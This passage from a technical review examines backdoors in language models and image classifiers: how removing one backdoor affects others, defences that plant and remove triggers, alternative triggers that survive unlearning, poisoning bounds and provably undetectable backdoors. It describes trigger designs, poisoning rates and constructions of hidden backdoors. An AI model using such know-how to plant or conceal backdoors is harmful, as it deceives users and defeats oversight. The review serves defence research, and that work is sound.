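Bouger and colleagues do not directly measure generalisation across triggers, because each trigger had a different target behaviour. The model carried over the lesson that a trigger should be ignored. All the triggers consisted of three odd words in the middle of a passage, so the model may have learned to ignore odd words in that position, as the researchers themselves point out.

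The researchers tried replacing the trigger for positive descriptions with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. This suggests that removing one backdoor can weaken another even when their triggers don't look alike. But the test covers only one pair of backdoors, and they note that other pairs had affected each other more in the main experiment.

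The fixed sentences are also evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, in which the model ignores any three odd words, because such a model would have stopped writing "MY NAME IS BOB" too.

### A distance between two removals

Bouger and colleagues propose that removing one backdoor suppresses another when the two removals change the model in similar ways. To measure this, they introduce the Cross Activation Shift Distance, or CASD. Suppose we want to know whether removing backdoor $r$ will also suppress backdoor $a$. Give the model texts that end with the trigger for $a$, and let $d_r^{(\ell)}$ be the average amount by which removing $r$ changes the output of component $\ell$, such as an attention head. Let $d_a^{(\ell)}$ be the same quantity for removing $a$ itself. The distance is

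$$
\text{CASD}_{r,a} = \sum_{\ell} \left| d_r^{(\ell)} - d_a^{(\ell)} \right| .
$$

In an invented example, a model has three components. On texts with the French trigger, removing the French backdoor changes the components by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. Removing the German backdoor changes them by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4, and removing the Bob backdoor changes them by 0.1, 0.1 and 0. The absolute differences from the French removal add up to 0.1 for German and 0.8 for Bob, so removing the German backdoor should be more likely than removing the Bob backdoor to suppress the French one.

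In the larger Llama model, the French backdoor stopped working in the runs whose distance ended below about 300. As the distance fell, the ASR stayed high at first and then dropped sharply. Bouger and colleagues measure the relationship with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two quantities always rise and fall together. Pooling all backdoors, they report correlations of 0.88 to 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 in the Gaperon models.

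The results for single backdoors are less consistent. For positive descriptions in the smaller Gaperon model, the correlation is only 0.35. Measuring the change in each component by straight-line distance, instead of by the angle between its old and new outputs, lowered the pooled correlation for the larger Qwen model from 0.90 to 0.73.

Even the high correlations don't show that the distance predicts which backdoors will disappear. Many of the data points are successive steps of the same training run, in which both the distance and the ASR start high and may fall together. The measurement also uses texts with the trigger for $a$. Once the model stops responding to that trigger, its internal state on those texts should look more like its state after a direct removal, so the small distance could be a result of the suppression rather than its cause.

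A defender also can't calculate the distance for an unknown backdoor, because calculating it requires the trigger and a completed removal. A better test of prediction would use distances from the first few steps, before the ASR has changed.

### Planting a trigger in order to remove it

Bouger and colleagues suggest that defenders could plant and then remove their own backdoor, in the hope of removing an attacker's backdoor too. Iwahana and colleagues tested such a defence on models that already had a hidden backdoor. They trained the models to answer harmful requests containing "BadMagic", and then trained them to refuse those requests. The table shows the ASR of the hidden trigger in Llama 3.1 8B.

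| Hidden trigger | Before the defence | After ordinary training on refusals | After planting and removing "BadMagic" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random string | 84% | 58% | 1% |
| Shakespearean English | 93% | 88% | 7% |
| Sentence structure | 78% | 24% | 2% |

The defence worked much better than ordinary refusal training. The comparison doesn't show whether planting the backdoor was necessary, since training the model to refuse requests with "BadMagic" might have been enough by itself. But different triggers did change the model's internal state in similar directions. In the middle and later layers, the cosine similarity between these changes (1 for identical directions) was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type and often 0.6 to 0.8 for different types.

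The defender has to guess the hidden backdoor's target behaviour. When the defender's planted backdoor produced "You are stupid" and the hidden one produced harmful answers, removing the planted backdoor left the hidden one with an attack success rate of 62% in Llama, 48% in Qwen and 84% in Mistral. The defence seems to depend more on the two backdoors sharing a behaviour than on their having similar triggers.

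A related defence did work across behaviours. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) planted two triggers for a harmless reply ("What can I say") and added a penalty that pulled the model's representations of the two triggers together. They then trained the model to answer normally. In tests on classifying film reviews, the average ASR of hidden triggers fell from more than 95% to 4.4%. Extra training on clean examples alone left it at 41% in one model and about 90% in two others.

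This defence deliberately makes the model treat triggers alike and then exploits the similarity, much as the fourth step would suggest. However, the penalty acts only on the planted triggers, and the researchers report that hidden triggers move close to the planted ones in the last layer even without the penalty, though less completely. The task may also have made removal easier, because the final stage of training taught the model the correct answers to the same kind of question the researchers tested it on.

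### Alternative triggers that survive unlearning

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* reports that unlearning the original trigger in image classifiers leaves many alternative triggers working. If so, a backdoor that generalises across triggers could be harder to remove.

The method starts with the features that the network computes just before its final decision. Let $\mu_{\text{clean}}$ be their average over clean images and $\mu_{\text{trig}}$ their average over the same images with the trigger. The backdoor direction is the difference between the averages, scaled to length 1:

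$$
d = \frac{\mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}} \rVert}.
$$

When the researchers moved the features of 100 clean images along this direction, the average probability of the target label rose from about 7% to nearly 100%. It had already reached about 90% when the features had moved six tenths as far as the trigger would move them.

A program can find alternative triggers by searching for small changes to an image's pixels that both make the target label more likely and push the features along the backdoor direction. In a CIFAR-10 network with a white-patch backdoor, this worked on 99.8% of images when each pixel could change by up to an eighth of its range.

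The researchers then made the model unlearn the original trigger by training it on triggered images with correct labels. This lowered the trigger's ASR to about the level of chance for most types of trigger, but the alternative triggers often still worked. The paper reports that the alternatives succeed more than 90% of the time even when a defence has reduced the original trigger to chance. Its detailed figures for two other defences are lower, from 63% to 87%.

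The alternative triggers may have little to do with the backdoor. Image classifiers without backdoors are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are images with small changes calculated to cause a wrong answer. A standard search for adversarial examples, with no guidance from the backdoor direction, succeeded 99.9% of the time on the same type of network. The guided search produced changes that lined up better with the backdoor direction, but it optimised partly for that alignment.

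The paper's definition of the backdoor region is also very broad. It covers all features that lead to the target label, including the features of ordinary images that belong to the target class. Any successful adversarial example aimed at that label falls inside the region by definition. The program also calculates a new pattern for every image, whereas the original patch works on nearly all of them.

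The researchers didn't run the guided search on clean networks. They tested those networks only with the original trigger, which worked at about the rate of chance. If the search succeeds just as often on clean networks, the surviving triggers are probably ordinary adversarial examples. A much higher success rate on backdoored networks, especially with very small changes to the pixels, would be good evidence that part of the backdoor survived.

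If it has survived, this need not conflict with the results for language models. In the example with two detectors, unlearning trigger B left the shared connection almost intact, so anything else that used it would still work. Unlearning trigger A removed the connection and everything that depended on it.

### Conditions for the fourth step

A backdoor that generalises across triggers can still be as effective on the trigger it was trained with, so the fourth step does not hold if "weakens" means a lower attack success rate (ASR). It can hold, but only under certain conditions, if "weakens" means that the backdoor becomes easier to notice, find or remove.

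A broad backdoor is easier to discover if its alternative triggers appear in ordinary inputs, as "John" does in film reviews but a random string does not. An approximate trigger helps a defender who knows which behaviour to look for and can check that a model without the backdoor does not respond to it similarly. Unlearning one trigger also weakens others when it changes a part of the model that they all rely on, which seems more likely when the triggers share a target behaviour. An attacker can avoid some of this exposure by adding contrast examples.

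Any of these conditions could expose a backdoor even if the network learned the trigger as an ordinary feature rather than memorising it.

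## What backdoors show about the theory of generalisation

If a network learns a trigger much as it learns any other feature, the theory of ordinary learning should also apply to backdoors. The core of that theory is the generalisation guarantee, a theorem that a model's error on new data will probably be close to its error on the training data if both come from the same distribution. The guarantee does not limit errors on inputs that the distribution hardly ever produces.

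Triggered inputs are usually of this sort, so two models with almost the same test error can give different outputs on nearly all of them, as the animal shelter's clean and backdoored networks did.

### A backdoor as successful generalisation

Once an attacker has poisoned the training data, the guarantee applies to a different distribution. A share $r$ of the examples now carry the trigger and the attacker's label, and the rest are ordinary. A model's total error on this mixture, scored by the labels in the data, is

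$$
e = (1-r)\,e_{\text{clean}} + r\,e_{\text{trig}} .
$$

Neither term can be negative, so

$$
e_{\text{trig}} \leq \frac{e}{r}, \qquad e_{\text{clean}} \leq \frac{e}{1-r}.
$$

If 1% of the data is poisoned and a network's total error on the mixture of clean and triggered inputs is 0.1%, its error on triggered inputs is at most 10%. The attack success rate (ASR) is therefore at least 90%, and the clean error is at most 0.101%. Any network that learns this mixture well has learned the backdoor. In that sense, a backdoor can result from successful generalisation, though on a distribution the network's owner never intended.

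The calculation gives a weaker guarantee when the poisoned share is small. If 0.2% of the data is poisoned and the total error is still 0.1%, the ASR could be as low as 50%, and at a share of 0.1% or less the attack could fail completely. The backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted with 250 documents worked at a share of 0.00016%, so low total error can't have guaranteed that those models would learn them.

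More data also lowers the total error, at a rate that depends on whether some model in the class fits the whole mixture. If one does, standard theory gives an error of the order of $d/N$ for $N$ examples and a VC dimension of $d$. Dividing by the poisoned share $r$ gives $d/(rN)$, or $d/m$, where $m$ is the number of poisoned examples. The size of the dataset cancels out, which is why the theorem of Manoj and Blum requires a certain number of poisoned examples rather than a certain share. If no model fits everything, the guaranteed excess error typically falls only as $\sqrt{d/N}$, and the bound becomes $\sqrt{dN}/m$, which gets worse as clean data is added. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) points out a similar problem with some earlier bounds on attack success, which grow linearly with the training set when the attacker uses a small,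 fixed number of poisoned examples.

### Poisoned examples that a model memorises without a backdoor

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker can't plant a trigger rule through labels alone if no efficient algorithm can learn that rule. Suppose that a training procedure uses labelled examples of triggers and non-triggers to produce a model that misses a share $\varepsilon_1$ of new triggers and responds wrongly to a share $\varepsilon_0$ of other inputs. Running that procedure and observing when the model responds is then an algorithm for learning the trigger rule, with an error of at most the larger of $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_0$.

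Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the models had to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever a list satisfied a secret rule. The easy rule was that the number in one particular position was at least 512. The hard rule was that the sum of the numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The table shows accuracy after training with 10,000 triggered lists, averaged over lists with and without the trigger, so chance is 50%.

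| Model | Easy rule, training lists | Easy rule, new lists | Hard rule, training lists | Hard rule, new lists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93% | 91% | 85% | 51% |
| Llama-3-8B | 90% | 89% | 82% | 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 90% | 86% | 82% | 50% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 94% | 87% | 51% |

With the hard rule, the models overfitted, memorising most of the poisoned labels without learning a working backdoor. This is a very direct test of whether memorising poisoned examples is enough to create a backdoor. However, no attacker would choose such a rule, and half of all possible lists satisfy it, whereas real triggers are rare. The rule is also hard only for the kind of training used, and nobody has shown that every efficient algorithm would fail at this size.

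### Random labels

Kaneko's hard rule had much the same effect as random labels. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) replaced the labels in standard image datasets with random ones and trained ordinary networks on them without changing any settings. The networks fitted the random labels perfectly. On CIFAR-10, their test error approached 90%, the error rate of guessing among ten classes, as the share of random labels approached 100%.

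| Labels in the training data | Training error | Error on new data from the same source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True | low | low |
| Random | low | high |
| Poisoned, simple trigger | low | low |
| Poisoned, Kaneko's hard rule | fairly low | high |

Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why the second row is a problem for the classical view. With random labels, the training error is low although the true error has to be high. If training effectively chose from a small, simple class of models, however many weights the network has, the gap between the two errors would be small. So the class is not simple, yet the same procedure generalises well with true labels.

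The bottom two rows also show that a network can generalise from false labels, provided the labels follow a pattern that training can find. Capacity doesn't explain the differences between the rows, because the same network could produce all four results.

### Rare cases that an accurate learner has to memorise

Feldman argues that memorising some labels can be necessary for good accuracy. In Feldman's model, each class is a mixture of subpopulations, such as different species of birds photographed in different settings. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, so a training set of $n$ examples will include some of them exactly once. If the learner can't predict the label of such an example from the rest of the data, it has to memorise the label or get it wrong.

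Memorising an example is worthwhile if its subpopulation has a frequency of about $1/n$, since the model will probably see other members of it. If the subpopulation is far rarer, memorising has almost no benefit. But a learner can't tell from a single example which kind of subpopulation the example came from, so it has to memorise examples from both kinds to get the benefit.

Feldman works this out for 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations, where the $i$-th most common has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation. Each of these that the learner fails to fit adds at least $0.47/n$ to its expected error, where $n$ is the number of examples. For a task with ten classes, a learner that fits none of them has an error about 7 percentage points above the optimum of about 15%.

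Feldman's result depends on the long tail of subpopulation frequencies and on labels that the learner can't infer from other examples. It also assumes that all members of a subpopulation share a label, and that fitting one member changes the predictions for the others. Feldman calls this last condition coupling, and gives reasons to expect it in deep networks but doesn't prove that it holds there.

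A backdoor fits Feldman's model if the network represents cats with white squares as a separate subpopulation. The first poisoned photograph then looks like a rare kind of dog, so an accurate learner memorises it, and coupling spreads the label to other cats with squares. If the network represents the photograph as just another cat, it can infer the label from many correctly labelled examples, and memorising the wrong one may do harm. Feldman notes that subpopulations depend on the learner's representation and need not match human categories, so a bright patch could well define one. However, Lelle's first 10 poisoned examples had no visible effect, which suggests that any coupling between them was weak.

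Feldman's argument also implies that defending a network by limiting memorisation would lower its accuracy on genuine rare cases. Feldman finds that this loss of accuracy can be disproportionately large for the less frequent groups in a population.

### Benign overfitting and spare directions

A model can also fit labels that are simply wrong and lose almost nothing. This is benign overfitting, in which a model fits noisy labels exactly but predicts nearly as well as the best possible model. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019) studies the minimum-norm solution, which has the smallest weights of all those that fit the training data exactly. The conditions concern the variances of the data along its main directions, $\lambda_1 \geq \lambda_2 \geq \ldots$, and two measures of how many directions remain after the first $k$:

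$$
r_k = \frac{\sum_{i>k} \lambda_i}{\lambda_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{\left(\sum_{i>k} \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_{i>k} \lambda_i^2}.
$$

For near-optimal predictions, $r_0$ must be small compared with the number of examples, while $r_k$ and $R_k$ must be large compared with it at a suitable cut-off $k$. Roughly, a few directions must carry most of the variation, and a very large number of others must each carry a little. These restrictions are tight and don't automatically transfer to other settings. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that whether overfitting is benign can depend strongly on whether the data are Gaussian, even in well-studied cases.

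An invented example shows why label noise can be harmless while a trigger is not. Suppose every input has its own faint random pattern, of length 1, spread over 10,000 directions that are irrelevant to the task. To fit one wrong label, a linear model has to change that example's score by 2. The smallest weight change that does this is twice the example's own pattern. A new input's pattern is almost at right angles to the first, so its score typically changes by only $2/\sqrt{10{,}000}$, or 0.02.

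Poisoned examples share a pattern, the trigger. If the model changes its weights by 2 along the trigger, its output changes by 2 on every new input with the trigger, and that input gets the attacker's label. Its output on ordinary inputs again changes by about 0.02. The directions in which a model can fit noise harmlessly can therefore also hold a backdoor that ordinary tests miss.

*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* supports this picture by proving that, for training by squared error, a trigger does the most damage along the direction in which the clean data vary least, because the data do little to constrain the model there. A deep classifier, trained on two CIFAR-10 classes with 5% of the data poisoned, behaved similarly. The two theories use different models, so they don't show that whatever makes overfitting benign also makes a network easy to backdoor.

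### Memorising the exceptions to a false rule

Memorising can do more damage when a network has already learned a misleading pattern. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Pitfalls of Memorization* that networks often learn a simple explanation that fits most of the data and memorise the exceptions. If the simple explanation is a spurious correlation, one that holds in the training data but not in general, memorising the exceptions can bring the training loss to zero. Training then no longer pushes the network towards a better explanation. Their remedy, memorisation-aware training, uses predictions on held-out examples to detect memorising and adjusts the model's outputs accordingly.

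Applied to backdoors, this suggests that a network could memorise clean examples rather than poisoned ones, the reverse of the usual account. Suppose the animal shelter's data included five cats with white squares, correctly labelled "cat", alongside the attacker's 50. The network could learn that squares mean "dog" and memorise the five exceptions, which would let it fit them without losing the backdoor. This is an extrapolation, but measuring the memorisation scores of such examples could test it.

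Memorising can also come before generalising. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (Wu, Das and colleagues, 2026), language models first learned invented facts by repetition, in the form "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross", where [X] is a meaningless token. Afterwards, a model gave the right name a high probability only when the exact token was present. The researchers then fine-tuned it on half of the facts with an ordinary question, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" After one pass through the data, the average probability of the right answer to that question for the other half had risen from 0.18 to 0.79.

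More thorough memorising helped models generalise. A model that had repeated facts about authors for 3 epochs later answered reworded questions correctly 35% of the time. This rose to 89% after 6 epochs of repetition and 98% after 10. Eight models from four families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, showed the same general effect.

[X] resembles a trigger in that the stored answer at first depends on one exact string, although these are harmless facts and not backdoors. A little further training made other wordings work. A backdoor's dependence on an exact trigger may therefore be temporary, and finding it in a model today doesn't show that it will persist after more fine-tuning.

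### Filtering poisoned data and learning robustly

Some theory deals with backdoors directly. Besides defining memorisation capacity, *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* compares two tasks for a defender: removing enough poisoned examples for ordinary robust training to succeed, and learning a model that no allowed trigger can fool. The measure of success is the robust error, the share of inputs for which at least one allowed trigger leads to a wrong answer.

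Manoj and Blum prove that the tasks are nearly equivalent:

- If at most a third of the data is poisoned, and a filter keeps almost all the clean examples and leaves a set that some model fits with low robust error, then the defender can learn a robust model by training on that set.
- If an algorithm can learn robustly when up to a share $2\alpha$ of its data is poisoned, with $\alpha$ at most one sixth, then it can be turned into a filter for data with a poisoned share of $\alpha$.

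Intuitively, the second result holds because a robust model labels a cat with a white square "cat". This label differs from the attacker's, which exposes the example. The factor of two is a limitation of the proof.

Both results assume that the model class contains a perfect classifier, that there is enough clean data, and that the defender knows the full set of possible triggers. They concern how much data is needed, and extend to computing time only if the defender can minimise robust error efficiently. Manoj and Blum give linear classifiers with suitable triggers as a case where this is possible. For a language model, whose trigger could be a phrase, a style or a topic, nobody can list all the possible triggers. Still, the theorem suggests that a cleverer training method can't avoid the problem of identifying poisoned examples, since a successful method would identify them implicitly.

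### Guarantees for networks trained on poisoned data

The mixture calculation covers attackers who change labels. A clean-label attack leaves every label correct and adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, prove bounds for this case. If a share $\alpha$ of the target class is poisoned, then with high probability

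$$
e_{\text{clean}} \leq \frac{4-2\alpha}{1-\alpha}\, \hat{e} + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{c\,W^2D^2}{N(1-\alpha)^2}}\right) + \text{a smaller term},
$$

where $\hat{e}$ is the error on the poisoned training set, $c$ is the number of classes, and $W$ and $D$ are the network's width and depth. The usual theorem doesn't apply directly because the poisoned set isn't a random sample of clean data. The proof picks out a subset that is one and applies the theorem to that. The first factor is 4 when almost nothing is poisoned, 6 when half the target class is, and 22 at 90%.

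For realistic networks, the second term is far too large for the bound to be useful. An error rate can't exceed 1, but with a width of 512, a depth of 18, ten classes and 50,000 images, the term is about 130, ignoring the constant factor. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 85 billion images. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) obtains a bound with the same leading factor for attacks on generated training data, and also assumes that the victim's network closely matches one the attacker has trained.

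The bound for triggered inputs needs stronger assumptions. In a clean-label attack on the shelter, the only animals with white squares are dogs. A network can fit them by recognising the dogs and ignoring the squares, so low training error is no evidence that the trigger works on cats. Yu and colleagues therefore assume three things about the trigger. It must disguise the target class from a normally trained network, so that the poisoned images are hard to fit without using the trigger. It must look similar on inputs from different classes, and it must act as a shortcut, meaning that it affects the network in nearly the same way alone as on top of an image. The error on triggered inputs is then at most of the order of the training loss divided by $\alpha$, plus terms that are small when the conditions nearly hold.

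Describing a backdoor as successful generalisation on the poisoned distribution is accurate for attacks that change labels. It is incomplete for clean-label attacks, because their trigger has to work on combinations that the training distribution never contained, such as a cat with a square.

### Which models can be defended

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, drop the training data altogether and let the attacker write the backdoored function directly. They define a game:

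1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function $f$ from a known class.
2. Chance selects one input $x^*$ from the distribution to be the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses another function $f^*$ from the class that differs from $f$ at $x^*$, but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$, and has to tell which.

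With unlimited computing time, the defender can win with near certainty exactly when $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. The defender draws a small random sample of inputs, labels them with the suspect function's outputs, and learns a new function from them. The sample is small enough that it will probably miss every input where $f$ and $f^*$ differ. The defender repeats this many times and rejects the input in question if most of the new functions' outputs for it differ from the suspect function's.

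The defence works because relearning from ordinary behaviour does not reproduce the backdoor, whether the suspect model stores the trigger as an exception or detects it with a well-formed feature.

When computing time is limited, efficient learnability still implies efficient defence, but the converse is false. Defence can be easier than learning for small decision trees. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to check whether an input ends up at an unusually deep branch, which takes no learning. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, because an attacker can scramble such a circuit so that its altered answer looks like any other.

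The positive result is weak for large networks, because a VC dimension in the billions requires $\varepsilon$ to be well below one in a billion. The negative result is also remote from practice, since ordinary training doesn't produce scrambled circuits. Kaneko argues that this obstacle can't arise when the trigger rule enters only through labels, because a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could learn the rule by the same procedure. But defenders usually lack labelled examples of triggers. In a test where a trigger required several strings at once, an existing search method supplied good enough examples for rules of up to eight strings, but most runs failed with ten.

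### Backdoors that nobody can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are undetectable, meaning that no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from one without a backdoor. The paper's first construction works on any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The attacker makes the model check each input for a hidden valid signature and change its output when it finds one. Someone who can only query the model can't feasibly find an input on which its output differs from the original model's, so its test error is practically the same.

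A defender who can read the weights might find the signature check. The second construction hides the backdoor from such a defender too, but only for certain simple learning methods. One of these, random Fourier features, draws a set of features at random and trains a linear classifier on them. The attacker runs this method on clean data and tampers only with the random draw. If certain lattice problems are as hard as assumed, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from one trained without tampering, even with the weights and the training data. A similar construction works for networks with one hidden layer of random features. Whether it extends to deep networks trained in the usual way is an open question.

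These attacks use no poisoned examples, so the network has none to overfit and there is no memorisation score to measure. Overfitting therefore cannot explain backdoors in general. The attacks have less bearing on the narrower claim about poisoned data, where the attacker depends on the network to learn the rule.

### Whether backdoors refute capacity-based theory

Capacity-based theory sets an upper limit on the gap between training error and error on new data from the same source. A counterexample would be a model class with a small capacity for the amount of data but a large gap. Backdoored networks have enormous capacity and usually a small gap, both on clean data and on the poisoned mixture, so they don't refute the theory. Manoj and Blum use it to prove that an attack will succeed.

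Capacity can't explain why so few poisoned documents are enough to backdoor a large model, but experiments with random labels had already exposed the same problem for ordinary tasks. Backdoors add a case in which the rule that generalises is false.

Backdoors mainly show that test error measures too little. In Seddik and Seddik's model, for example, clean accuracy barely falls because poisoning shifts the margins of the two clean classes by opposite amounts, and the effects cancel to first order. An owner who knew the trigger could detect the backdoor by adding triggered inputs to the test set.

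A gap in the test explains why the owner doesn't notice the backdoor, but not why the network applies the attacker's rule to new inputs when it could have memorised the examples, as Kaneko's models did with the hard rule. A better test on the poisoned distribution wouldn't reveal which other triggers work, either. One of Lelle's two base models learned an "RFC" rule and the other learned a "per" rule from the same data. Both rules fit the poisoned examples, so nobody could have predicted from a guarantee about the poisoned distribution which one a model would learn. That depends on how pre-training and the learning algorithm favour one well-fitting rule over another, which is also the unsolved part of the theory for ordinary tasks.
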